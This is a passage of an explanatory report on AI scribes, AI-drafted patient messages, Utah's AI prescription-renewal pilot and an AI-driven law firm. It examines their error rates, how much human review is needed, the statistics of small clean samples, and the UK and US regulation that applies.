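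The judge in such a case can rule without deciding how accurate the tool is in general. Murguia had no error rate for Google Translate and didn't need one, because the dispute was about one question and one answer. He also didn't have to find that the translation had misled Cruz-Zamora, because the government had to prove consent and lost when the evidence left too much doubt. A hospital that is unsure about a translation has no similar rule to fall back on, since withholding the sheet may also harm the patient.

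Very few translations get this kind of checking. If Wolting had found nothing, there would have been no prosecution and no hearing, even if Cruz-Zamora had misunderstood every question. Many defendants also plead guilty before anyone tests the evidence, and some can't pay for an interpreter to review it. A police force that sampled saved conversations to measure the error rate would need to include stops where the officer found nothing.

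## Clinical notes and patient messages drafted by AI

Cruz-Zamora's lawyer had a strong reason to look for a mistranslation, but nobody has a similar reason to look for errors in a patient's medical record. The next reader is usually another doctor, who assumes that the colleague who signed the note checked it and may prescribe a drug based on it.

An AI scribe listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note for the doctor to sign. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly a third of medical groups had adopted one by early 2024. England's health service uses 27 scribes, according to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026). One English patient was told they had demyelination, the nerve damage behind multiple sclerosis, after a scribe dropped the first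 word from a test result that read "null demyelination".

### From the recording to the signature

A phone or computer records the conversation, and speech-recognition software transcribes it. A language model then picks out what seems medically relevant and arranges it under headings such as history, examination and plan. The doctor reads the draft, corrects it and signs it, and it enters the patient's record. Many AI scribes also draft letters to the patient.

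Each step can add errors. Speech recognition often mishears drug names. The language model also omits some details and invents others. In Anderson and colleagues' test, two scribes omitted a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found in *One note in three* that two of three commercial scribes invented physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. In one call, the doctor said she would normally examine the patient at that point but couldn't, and the note still had an examination section describing the rash.

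The doctor is meant to catch all of this before signing. The notes in Anderson and colleagues' test averaged 444 words, which take about two minutes to read. But checking a note against its source means replaying the conversation, and those visits averaged 13.4 minutes. A doctor with 20 patients would need about four and a half hours to replay the day's recordings. She will check the notes against her memory instead, whereas a translator reviewing a discharge sheet has the English text in front of her.

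A doctor's memory is least useful for catching omissions, because nothing in the note prompts the doctor to think of the missing fact. A scribe could link each sentence to the part of the transcript it came from, which would make an invented examination easy to spot, but this wouldn't reveal an omitted allergy because the note would have no sentence about it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to Fox and colleagues' study, found that language models also struggle with omissions, doing little better than chance at noticing them when asked to check notes.

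### What dictation showed about checking

Doctors relied on speech recognition long before AI scribes existed. They dictated a note, software transcribed it, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) followed 217 notes from two American health organisations through these stages. They made their own careful transcript of each recording and counted every difference between it and the note at each stage. Two physicians judged which errors were clinically significant, meaning they could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note.

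| Stage | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one such error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 7.4 | 468 | 138 (64%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 32 (15%) |
| After the doctor signed | 0.3 | 21 | 17 (8%) |

The transcriptionists cut the number of significant errors by 91%, and the doctors then cut the remaining errors by 49%. The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, who saw only the errors the transcriptionists had missed. But the transcriptionists specialized in this editing and had the recording available as they worked. The doctors typically signed about a day after the text came back, and one took 146 days.

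One error that remained after both reviews was in a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller. The doctor had dictated 5 milligrams every four hours "as needed", but the signed note left out those two words, so it read as an instruction to take the drug around the clock.

An AI scribe removes the transcriptionist from this process and adds a language model, which rewrites the conversation instead of just transcribing it. We therefore can't infer the error rate with a scribe from the low error rate in signed dictated notes. If Zhou and colleagues' doctors had worked without a transcriptionist and still removed only 49% of the significant errors, about 240 would have remained in the signed notes instead of 21. They would probably have removed more, because many of the original errors were obvious nonsense.

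Some doctors skipped their review and let notes go out stamped "dictated but not read". The stamp is accurate, but it gives a doctor little legal protection. A negligence claim depends on whether she took reasonable care, and the stamp is her own written statement that she skipped a check. It also doesn't help the next doctor much, since it doesn't show which word is wrong, and he may have to treat the patient before he can ask her.

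### How many errors scribes make

Anderson and colleagues played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five AI scribes between December 2024 and February 2025. They compared each note with a list of the key facts it should have contained, and two clinicians rated how much harm each error could do. Scribe E was a free product that didn't provide a full transcript.

| Scribe | Transcript errors per visit | Key facts missing or wrong | Errors per visit that could cause moderate to severe harm |
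|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 | 16.7% | 2.6 |
| B | 6.3 | 23.2% | 1.9 |
| C | 20.9 | 22.1% | 1.4 |
| D | 22.1 | 23.3% | 3.0 |
| E | – | 46.1% | 6.2 |

Scribe C made three times as many transcript errors as Scribe A, but its notes contained fewer dangerous errors. With only 14 visits, that could be chance, but a hospital still shouldn't choose a scribe by the accuracy of its transcripts, because only about a fifth of the transcript errors reached the notes. About three-quarters of the errors in the notes were omissions. Most errors in the notes therefore seem to come from the language model.

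The worst error concerned a patient with pneumonia and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor said the patient needed immediate admission and an intravenous antibiotic. In Scribe E's note, this became a plan to consider admission and to start antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection.

The five scribes often missed different things. Only 36% of the key facts were right in all five notes, and only 4% were missing or garbled in all five. A hospital could run two scribes on the same visit and flag the differences for the doctor, which would expose some omissions that she wouldn't notice by reading one note. Nobody in the study tested this, and there might be too many flags to manage.

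Fox and colleagues ran a larger test in the summer of 2026. They put 142 consultations, mostly recordings or transcripts of simulated visits, through three commercial scribes to produce 565 notes. AI models searched the notes and proposed 5,898 errors important enough to consider. Two other AI reviewers then tried to refute each one, with a third breaking ties, and 618 errors remained. By this count, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. Excluding errors that were invented names or dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record would probably get right, the figure was 24.8%.

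The error count depends heavily on how strictly reviewers decide what counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues gave the same AI model a lenient instruction instead of a strict one on a sample of the notes, the share of proposed errors it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. The headline figure is probably low, because a physician shown nine of the rejected errors thought all nine were real.

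Much of the disagreement between published error rates comes from differences in how studies find and count errors. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working unaided found them in 6.2%. Another study counted sentences instead of notes, and found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. At that rate, a 30-sentence note would have a 36% chance of containing at least one such error, assuming the errors were independent.

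The fair comparison for AI notes is with doctors' own notes, which also contain errors. In a third study cited by Fox and colleagues, also by a vendor, raters found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of the notes physicians wrote for the same visits. In an independent comparison of 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers, the AI notes were rated lower on every aspect of quality, but the study used only five cases, and raters have disagreed badly when using a similar quality scale. The evidence favours notes written by people, though by a smaller margin than the raw error counts suggest.

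### Less tired doctors, but little proof of saved time

Doctors want AI scribes mainly because they dislike paperwork. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026) reviews randomised trials, which provide the strongest evidence that scribes help. In a trial by Lukac and colleagues, 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties used one of two scribes or worked as usual. On a 0-to-400 workload scale, scores fell by about 40 points with one scribe and 32 with the other, and work exhaustion also fell.

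*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that, among 263 clinicians in six American health systems, burnout in outpatient clinics fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with an AI scribe. This was a quality improvement study, not a randomised trial, and clinicians may be most hopeful about a new tool in the first month.

The evidence that AI scribes save time is weaker. Across the studies in the review, scribes reduced documentation time by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the confidence interval runs from a large saving to a moderate increase. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation in primary care, found that documentation fell from 36.3% of the visit to 11.2%, but visits were not significantly shorter, partly because providers spent time reviewing and editing the drafts.

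Time savings and a lighter burden on doctors do not show that the notes are safe, because a doctor who skims her drafts will save more time and feel less burdened than one who checks them properly. Lukac and colleagues' trial covered more than 48,000 visits with an AI scribe, but it used a survey of doctors to ask about errors and did not audit the notes. A trial could distinguish skimming from proper checking by comparing a random sample of signed notes with the recordings and reporting the errors alongside the minutes saved.

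### Why Britain doesn't regulate most scribes as medical devices

A medical device must meet regulatory requirements before a company can sell it, and an outside body must certify all but the lowest-risk devices. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, first issued guidance on AI scribes in April 2025. Sinclair McAusland explains in *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare* that, at that stage, NHS England treated a scribe as a device if it produced summaries for a medical purpose. That would have covered most scribes on the market, since they are designed to produce summaries.

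On July 29, 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in Britain, took a narrower view in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*. Under this guidance, a scribe is not a device if it only transcribes or summarises the visit, drafts letters or suggests billing and diagnostic codes from what people said, and leaves the result for a clinician to review. It becomes a device if its maker intends it to suggest diagnoses or treatments. The guidance doesn't apply in Northern Ireland, which follows EU law. NHS England has since removed its own explanation of the device rules, according to Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology*.

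Whether a product counts as a medical device depends on its maker's stated purpose, so two identical products can be classified differently. In the MHRA's example, a scribe only summarises visits but counts as a device because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects that marketing could matter more than how a product works in practice, and that responsibility will fall on individual clinicians and hospital trusts. The objection is a fair policy argument, but the MHRA was applying a legal definition based on intended purpose.

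In almost all of the MHRA's examples of exempt products, a clinician reviews the output. The agency doesn't clearly say whether a product without that review would also be exempt. The scribe in its examples that saves records unreviewed also orders tests by itself, which would make it a device anyway. A scribe that only saved unreviewed summaries might still have no "medical purpose", and so fall outside device regulation despite being riskier than the exempt products in the examples.

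Catching an exempt scribe's errors therefore depends almost entirely on the user's duty to check, since the scribe doesn't have to reach any accuracy score. NHS England's joint letter *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) tells hospital leaders that users remain responsible for reviewing, validating and approving a scribe's output before anyone relies on it for care. It also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

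A month later Healthwatch England, the official patients' watchdog, published examples of errors that this check had missed. One scribe wrote that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned. Another left out a consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. Patients often noticed the errors themselves. Like the Californian advocates' court translations, these are striking cases rather than a sample, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate.

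Hospitals could measure the error rate in signed notes. The current version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells them to audit clinical documentation continually and to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Checking 100 signed notes against their recordings would take roughly 25 hours, at 15 minutes each. If 31 contained an error, the true rate would probably be between about 22% and 40%. The hospital would also learn which errors its doctors were missing. It would have to keep the recordings long enough to audit them, and tell patients it was doing so. Patients don't have to give explicit consent to a scribe used for their own care, but Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that hospitals must be open about using one.

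### Doctors and software makers in the United States

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American physicians, also holds physicians responsible for work they do with AI, a position it took in 2024. In voluntary guidance written with the Coalition for Health AI in 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, asks them to monitor AI tools after they start using them and to report safety problems.

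Doctors and hospitals can better judge when to rely on a product's text if they know how the product was built and tested. From January 2025, federal certification rules required makers of health record software to disclose 31 facts about any predictive tool they supplied, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These included the data the tool learned from, its known risks, and how well it performed. People often called this label a "model card".

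HHS abolished the model card requirement in a rule known as HTI-5, which its health technology office, ONC, finalised on October 26, 2026. The proposal, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes 14 and revises seven. Most of it takes effect on December 27, 60 days after publication (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). ONC says the rule is meant to reduce the burden on developers and encourage competition. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) puts the saving at about 1.55 billion dollars.

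The change may matter less for scribes than for other medical AI. Nonalgorithmic gives sepsis alerts and scores that predict whether a patient will return to hospital as examples of tools that needed labels. A scribe that only writes up conversations may never have needed one. But the rule shows which way federal policy is moving, and a hospital that wants a scribe's error rates will have to ask for them in its contract. It should also ask how the vendor counted errors, given how much Fox and colleagues' results changed with the reviewer's instructions.

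### California's choice between a review and a warning

AI also drafts messages that go straight to patients, such as an explanation of a test result or a reply to a question about side effects. California regulates these under a 2024 law, AB 3030. It applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce "patient communications pertaining to patient clinical information", in the words of California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024). Each communication must include two things:

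- a disclaimer that generative AI produced it;
- clear instructions for reaching a human provider or another appropriate person.

According to Fox Rothschild's *Generative AI and California Health Care Facilities* (2024), the disclaimer must appear prominently at the beginning of an email and be displayed throughout an online chat. An audio message must include it at the start and the end.

Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified human provider has "read and reviewed" the message (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). The legislature added this exemption while it was considering the bill, according to the Medical Board of California (2024), which supported the bill. A clinic can therefore either have a provider check the message or send it unchecked with a warning.

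AB 3030 lets a clinic send a patient an AI-written message about insulin that nobody has reviewed, provided that it carries the disclaimer. If the clinic's software then translates the message into Vietnamese, the federal rule on translations requires a qualified translator to review the translation, even if it carries a disclaimer. The requirements differ although a wrong insulin dose is equally dangerous in both languages.

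The exemption also doesn't define a review. It sets no minimum time, and it doesn't require a record or that the reviewer be the patient's own doctor. A provider who glances at a draft and presses "send" has arguably read and reviewed it, so the message can go out without a careful check or a disclaimer to warn the patient. A clinic that finds the disclaimer embarrassing has a reason to prefer this. In a simulation described in a later section, doctors often missed errors in drafted replies.

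### Whether a patient can use the warning

A warning helps only if the reader can act on it. Patients can check what they already know, such as which drugs they take and what they are allergic to, so the patient in the Prozac case could see the mistake without medical training. But patients usually write to a clinic about something they don't know, such as whether a new symptom is dangerous. If a patient is wrongly told that it isn't, a line about generative AI at the top of the reply won't help him see the error.

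The instructions for reaching a person are more useful, because a worried patient can call. But they work well only if patients call more often about wrong messages than about right ones. Anderson and colleagues cite a study in which 7.1% of a language model's replies to patients carried a risk of severe harm. At that rate, 71 of every 1,000 unreviewed messages would carry that risk. If 5% of patients called, and they found wrong messages no more suspicious than right ones, they would catch three or four of the 71. Current models probably make fewer dangerous mistakes, but a better model wouldn't increase the share that patients catch.

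The disclaimer also looks the same on every unreviewed message, so patients will soon learn to ignore it. The MHRA calls warnings "the lowest level of risk reduction" and tells manufacturers to try safer design and other protections first. A clinic could make its warning more useful by asking the patient for a specific check, such as whether the message lists the right medicines and allergies. Patients often know these details, though checking them still wouldn't catch bad medical advice.

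Review is also fairly cheap. If a provider's time costs 150 dollars an hour and reading a draft takes two minutes, each review costs 5 dollars. If she catches half of the harmful errors, and each harmful error costs 10,000 dollars on average, reviewing every message is worthwhile when more than one in 1,000 contains such an error. A clinic that wants to rely on the disclaimer instead should have evidence that its software's error rate is lower than that, but AB 3030 doesn't require such evidence.

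## Two regulators that allow less than full checking

For prescription renewals, Utah has tried staged approval, which is more gradual than California's choice between a review and a disclaimer. Doctors check everything the software does at first, and the checks become lighter if the results are good. In England, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) has authorised an AI-driven law firm called Garfield, whose founders plan to relax their own checks in a similar way.

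### How Utah's software renews a prescription

A patient whose prescription runs out usually needs a doctor to renew it. Since the start of 2026, patients in Utah have been able to ask a chatbot run by the company Doctronic instead. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title.

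The patient proves his identity and photographs the label on his medicine. The software compares the label with Surescripts, a national record of prescriptions, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in his health. If it finds no problem, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends it to a pharmacy. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. It must pass the case to a doctor if the patient's condition is complex, the information conflicts, or something suggests a complication. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

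The agreement lists 192 drugs, including common treatments for blood pressure, cholesterol, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion still allows the diabetes drug metformin, even though the memo names kidney tests as useful information for anyone renewing it.

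Normally, only licensed professionals can prescribe. A 2024 Utah law, SB 149, created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and allows it to suspend particular state rules for a limited trial, if the agency that enforces them agrees. The state's licensing division promised not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice, or parts of its telehealth rules, as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement. Federal law still applies, and patients can still sue.

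The agreement divides the trial into three phases:

| Phase | Cases | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after it goes to the pharmacy |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Utah has since made phase one longer. Under the revised terms in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, doctors must review 250 prescriptions within a group of medications before that group can move to phase two, and the office must approve the move. If the groups are the nine drug classes in the original list, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance instead of 250.

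This improves on the original terms, under which nearly all of the first 250 patients might have wanted blood pressure pills. Doctronic could then have renewed blood thinners without advance review after testing hardly any blood thinner renewals.

### What 250 clean cases can show

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no harmful errors. The software could still make such errors occasionally and have been lucky. If it makes a harmful error in a share *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of finding none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the error rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

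(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 250 cases without a harmful error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 250, or about 1.2%. In a service that renews 100,000 prescriptions a year, that rate would mean 1,200 harmful errors a year.

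To support a limit of 0.1% on harmful errors, doctors would need to check about 3,000 cases and find none, whether the cases are prescriptions or discharge sheets. If they found one harmful error, they would need about 4,750 cases in total, and if they found two, about 6,300. Phases one and two of the original agreement cover 1,250 patients in all, which would support a limit no lower than 0.24% even if doctors found no harmful errors.

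A weak system can also pass a small test. Software that makes a harmful error in one out of 200 cases has a 29% chance of getting through 250 cases without one.

The limit applies only to the mix of cases in the batch. If 10 of the 250 prescriptions in the blood-thinner group were for rivaroxaban, and all 10 had no errors, the error rate for rivaroxaban alone could still be as high as 26%. Utah's move from one batch to several reduces this problem but can't remove it, because no trial of this size could test 190 drugs one by one.

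The calculation also assumes that the reviewing doctors notice every harmful error. If they notice only half, finding none in a batch of 250 is compatible with a true rate of 2.4%. The cases may not be independent either, because the revised rule counts prescriptions, whereas the agreement counted patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare, in *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third drug. If the software makes a mistake about one patient's kidney disease, it may get all three of his prescriptions wrong, or none of them. The 250 prescriptions then provide less information than 250 separate patients would.

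Evidence accumulates slowly in phase three. If Doctronic renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month, its doctors would review 50 to 100 of them, so reviewing 3,000 would take two and a half to five years. The office's current rules limit a trial to three years, including extensions.

### When the software changes

These figures apply only to the version of the software that doctors tested. If Doctronic replaces the language model after 250 clean cases, the count for the new model starts at zero. Three thousand clean cases spread evenly over three versions would support a limit of 0.3% for each version, not 0.1%.

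The old results still have some value if the change is small, but someone has to show that it is small. Doctronic could run the new version on the saved cases and look at every decision that differs. This works less well for a chatbot than for a program that sorts documents, because the new version may ask questions that the saved conversations don't answer. Doctronic would still need a fresh batch of cases with real patients.

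The agreement describes regular software updates and feeding patients' outcomes back into training, but it doesn't require Doctronic to restart the count after an update. Adam Oskowitz, the other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where doctors had found it too cautious. That is a reasonable aim, but the extra approvals would be the doubtful cases that the tested version had sent to a doctor. The results so far don't show how safely the software would approve those cases on its own.

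The health law scholar Michelle Mello calls a related risk "scope creep". She warns that once a customer accepts an AI tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with much less scrutiny than it first received, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

### How often the doctors agreed

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. When it recommended renewal, the reviewing doctor agreed 91% of the time and otherwise wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor reviewed these disputed cases and usually agreed with the software. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The doctors thought 31% of the cases the software sent to a doctor had not needed to be sent.

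Out of every 100 requests, the software recommended about 72 renewals. The first doctor approved about 66 of those, the second doctor approved about four more, and about two remained in dispute. The software was too cautious with about nine of the other 28 requests.

The 97% figure is biased upward because the second doctor looked only at cases where the first had hesitated, which could raise the approval rate but never lower it. If another doctor had also reviewed the 66 renewals that the first one approved, some would probably have failed.

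Even so, the second reviews provide a human baseline. Utah's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report that doctors agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other. If that holds up, much of the 9% disagreement reflects ordinary differences between doctors that no software could eliminate.

These results would have failed under a higher pass mark. Legion Health, which has a later Utah agreement to renew psychiatric drugs, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 renewals and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. The Doctronic agreement requires the company to measure this rate but sets no minimum. Even so, Legion could pass the first stage with four disagreements in 250, and the true rate of disagreement could then be as high as about 3.6%.

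Agreement with the doctors also doesn't show that the software is safe, because they judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If it never asked about black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding, a doctor reading its summary would see a patient with no symptoms and agree with the software. The American College of Physicians similarly argues that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

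The direct evidence on harm is reassuring but limited. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. An outside security test had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. The office also had no robust evidence of benefit at that point. Doctronic's own doctors carried out the reviews for the May results, and the state has since started an independent review.

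### Doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the service had gone live. In April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. They argued that a renewal is a medical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects or notice that the drug has stopped working.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the trial already met the standard of care because a doctor reviewed every renewal. That was a good answer about phase one, but the board objected mainly to what comes afterwards, and phase one is meant to find out whether the state can drop that review.

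Alan Smith, who chairs the board, gave a more specific example in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). The drug list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. Smith said that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds their medical situation has changed.

In May, the state proposed in a memo that before each renewal of three blood thinners, the software should ask about signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and send any case with a "yes" answer to a doctor. The patient would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. The office has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a headache medicine, from the list.

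Critics also objected that the software isn't required to see the patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs the patient collected, but not the patient's kidney function or why a specialist advised stopping a drug. According to the memo, many human prescribers don't see the full record either. Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the amount last dispensed, without asking the prescriber, and a busy doctor may approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. Requiring the full record would also exclude many of the roughly 22% of Utah adults who have no regular doctor.

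This is the right kind of comparison, since the alternative for many patients is a hurried doctor or no renewal at all. The memo also acknowledges the comparison's limits: a pharmacist may know the patient, an emergency doctor can examine him, and past test results matter most in long-term illness. The office decided to require Doctronic to encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and to record the reasons when they decline.

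Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, isn't against AI prescribing but thinks Utah should have demanded evidence about renewals before the launch. The main evidence in Doctronic's proposal was a study by its own scientists of 500 urgent-care appointments. The software's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Diagnosing a new sore throat is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another 90 days, so the study is weak evidence of how often the software would renew a prescription wrongly.

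Supporters of the trial think doctors oppose it partly to protect their jobs. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that drafts laws to license medical AI, told Perrone that the resistance comes mainly from economic fears. Doctors may have those fears, but ulcers are still dangerous for patients on blood thinners.

### Who answers for a bad renewal

Every renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor. The office's FAQ describes this doctor as an accountable practitioner behind every order and her licensing standards as "untouched". But the Doctronic agreement protects a doctor from discipline for unprofessional conduct if she relied on the software, acted only as the named prescriber, and had no contact with the patient. In phase three, the doctor behind most renewals would meet these conditions. She wouldn't risk her licence by lending her name, though a patient could still sue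 her.

Doctronic also claimed in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at 200 dollars or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the state proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and exempting renewals from the cap. The FAQ now tells patients that companies can't broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

The signed agreement does not require insurance, but according to the FAQ, companies must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. These options protect patients very differently. An insurer can pay a large claim even if the company fails, while a young company that insures itself can pay only what it has.

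### Utah at the end of 2026

Doctronic was still in phase one in the summer, though it told Perrone it expected to move to automatic renewals soon. Its first 12 months ended in October. In late November the FAQ still described any continuation as the office's decision, and did not announce one.

In October, Utah expanded the program by approving three more trials, which could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). One of them covers first prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Within a year of the Doctronic launch, Utah had therefore moved from letting software renew doctors' prescriptions to letting it issue first prescriptions.

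The new conditions are stricter. The acne software can prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, and only to adults with milder acne who aren't pregnant. At first, two independent doctors must approve every prescription. The company can apply for lighter checks only after at least 95% agreement, and only if the software has never missed a case it should have refused. That last condition is the most valuable because it keeps dangerous errors from being averaged with harmless disagreements.

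### Software that a doctor can check for herself

Utah can suspend its own rules but not those of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices across the United States. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a program isn't a device, and so is exempt from the FDA's device rules, if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline. It must make its recommendations to a health professional. Finally, the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

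A program might warn a doctor not to prescribe ibuprofen because the patient takes a blood thinner, and show her the entry in his record and the guideline. She could check both in a minute. If the program showed only a risk score of 0.83, she could accept or ignore the score but not check it.

The FDA explains the test in its guidance on clinical decision support software, which it revised in January 2026. It expects developers to describe in plain language what information the software uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how they tested it. Software for urgent decisions is unlikely to qualify, because the doctor wouldn't have time to review anything. The 2022 version generally required a program to offer a list of options. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against a program that offers only one, if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the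 other conditions.

Language models make the test harder to apply because they can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how they produced their advice. A doctor can still judge the advice without knowing how the model works if it cites a real guideline and the correct facts about the patient. But as with an AI scribe's note, she can't see a relevant fact that the model left out.

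The exemption requires that a doctor be able to check the advice, but it doesn't require her to do so. The software doesn't have to reach any accuracy score, and nobody has to measure how often doctors read the explanation. By contrast, Utah requires doctors to check everything at first, measures how often they disagree, and then plans to remove most of the checking.

Doctronic would have trouble using the exemption after phase one, when its software sends renewals straight to the pharmacy instead of recommending them to a professional who can review them first. Some experts told Perrone that the service already falls under FDA regulation, and Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had asked the agency for permission. The FDA said it had not authorised any AI chatbots, but it has signalled that it will mostly leave them alone. Utah's agreement is therefore the main control on the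 service for now.

### Garfield, the AI-driven law firm

Garfield helps small businesses in England and Wales recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Philip Young, a commercial litigator, founded it with Daniel Long, a quantum physicist. The software drafts a polite reminder to the debtor, then a formal letter threatening to sue, then the documents for the small claims court. The SRA announced in May 2025 that it had authorised the firm.

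In its announcement, the SRA explained that it had first sought reassurance about how Garfield would check the quality of its work, protect clients' information and manage the risk of fabricated text. Several limits followed:

- The software can't propose case law.
- It takes no step unless the client approves.
- Named solicitors are accountable for everything it produces.
- The firm must carry professional insurance, like any other firm of solicitors.

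The ban on case law removes the risk of fabricated citations with much less work than checking them would take. Clients lose little, because most disputes about an unpaid invoice depend on whether the customer ordered the goods and paid for them, not on precedent.

Client approval is a good check on only some errors. A builder knows who owes him money, how much and since when, so he will probably notice a wrong name or amount. He is unlikely to notice errors that only a lawyer would catch, such as a letter that gives the debtor too little time to reply or claims interest on the wrong legal basis.

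At launch, Young was checking every document himself, but he planned to move to sampling because of the cost. Garfield charged £7.50 for a letter threatening to sue. If a solicitor's time costs £150 an hour, a five-minute check costs £12.50, so the firm would lose money on every letter it checked. The SRA's announcement set no batch size or error rate for the change. The founders could decide when they had checked enough documents, but as solicitors they would be accountable if they decided too early.

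### Who may conduct a lawsuit

Four months later, a court ruling raised a question about this plan. In England and Wales, only authorised people may "conduct litigation", which includes starting a claim in court. In *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* (2025), a law firm was suing two former clients for unpaid fees. An unauthorised employee of the firm's solicitors had handled the claim. The High Court held that he could support a solicitor in conducting litigation but couldn't conduct it himself, even under supervision.

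Software isn't an authorised person either. As long as Young read every document before it went to court, he could fairly say that he was conducting the litigation and using the program to help. If the firm checked only a sample, no solicitor would see most of the claims before the firm filed them, and under the High Court's reasoning it would be much harder to argue that a solicitor was conducting the litigation.

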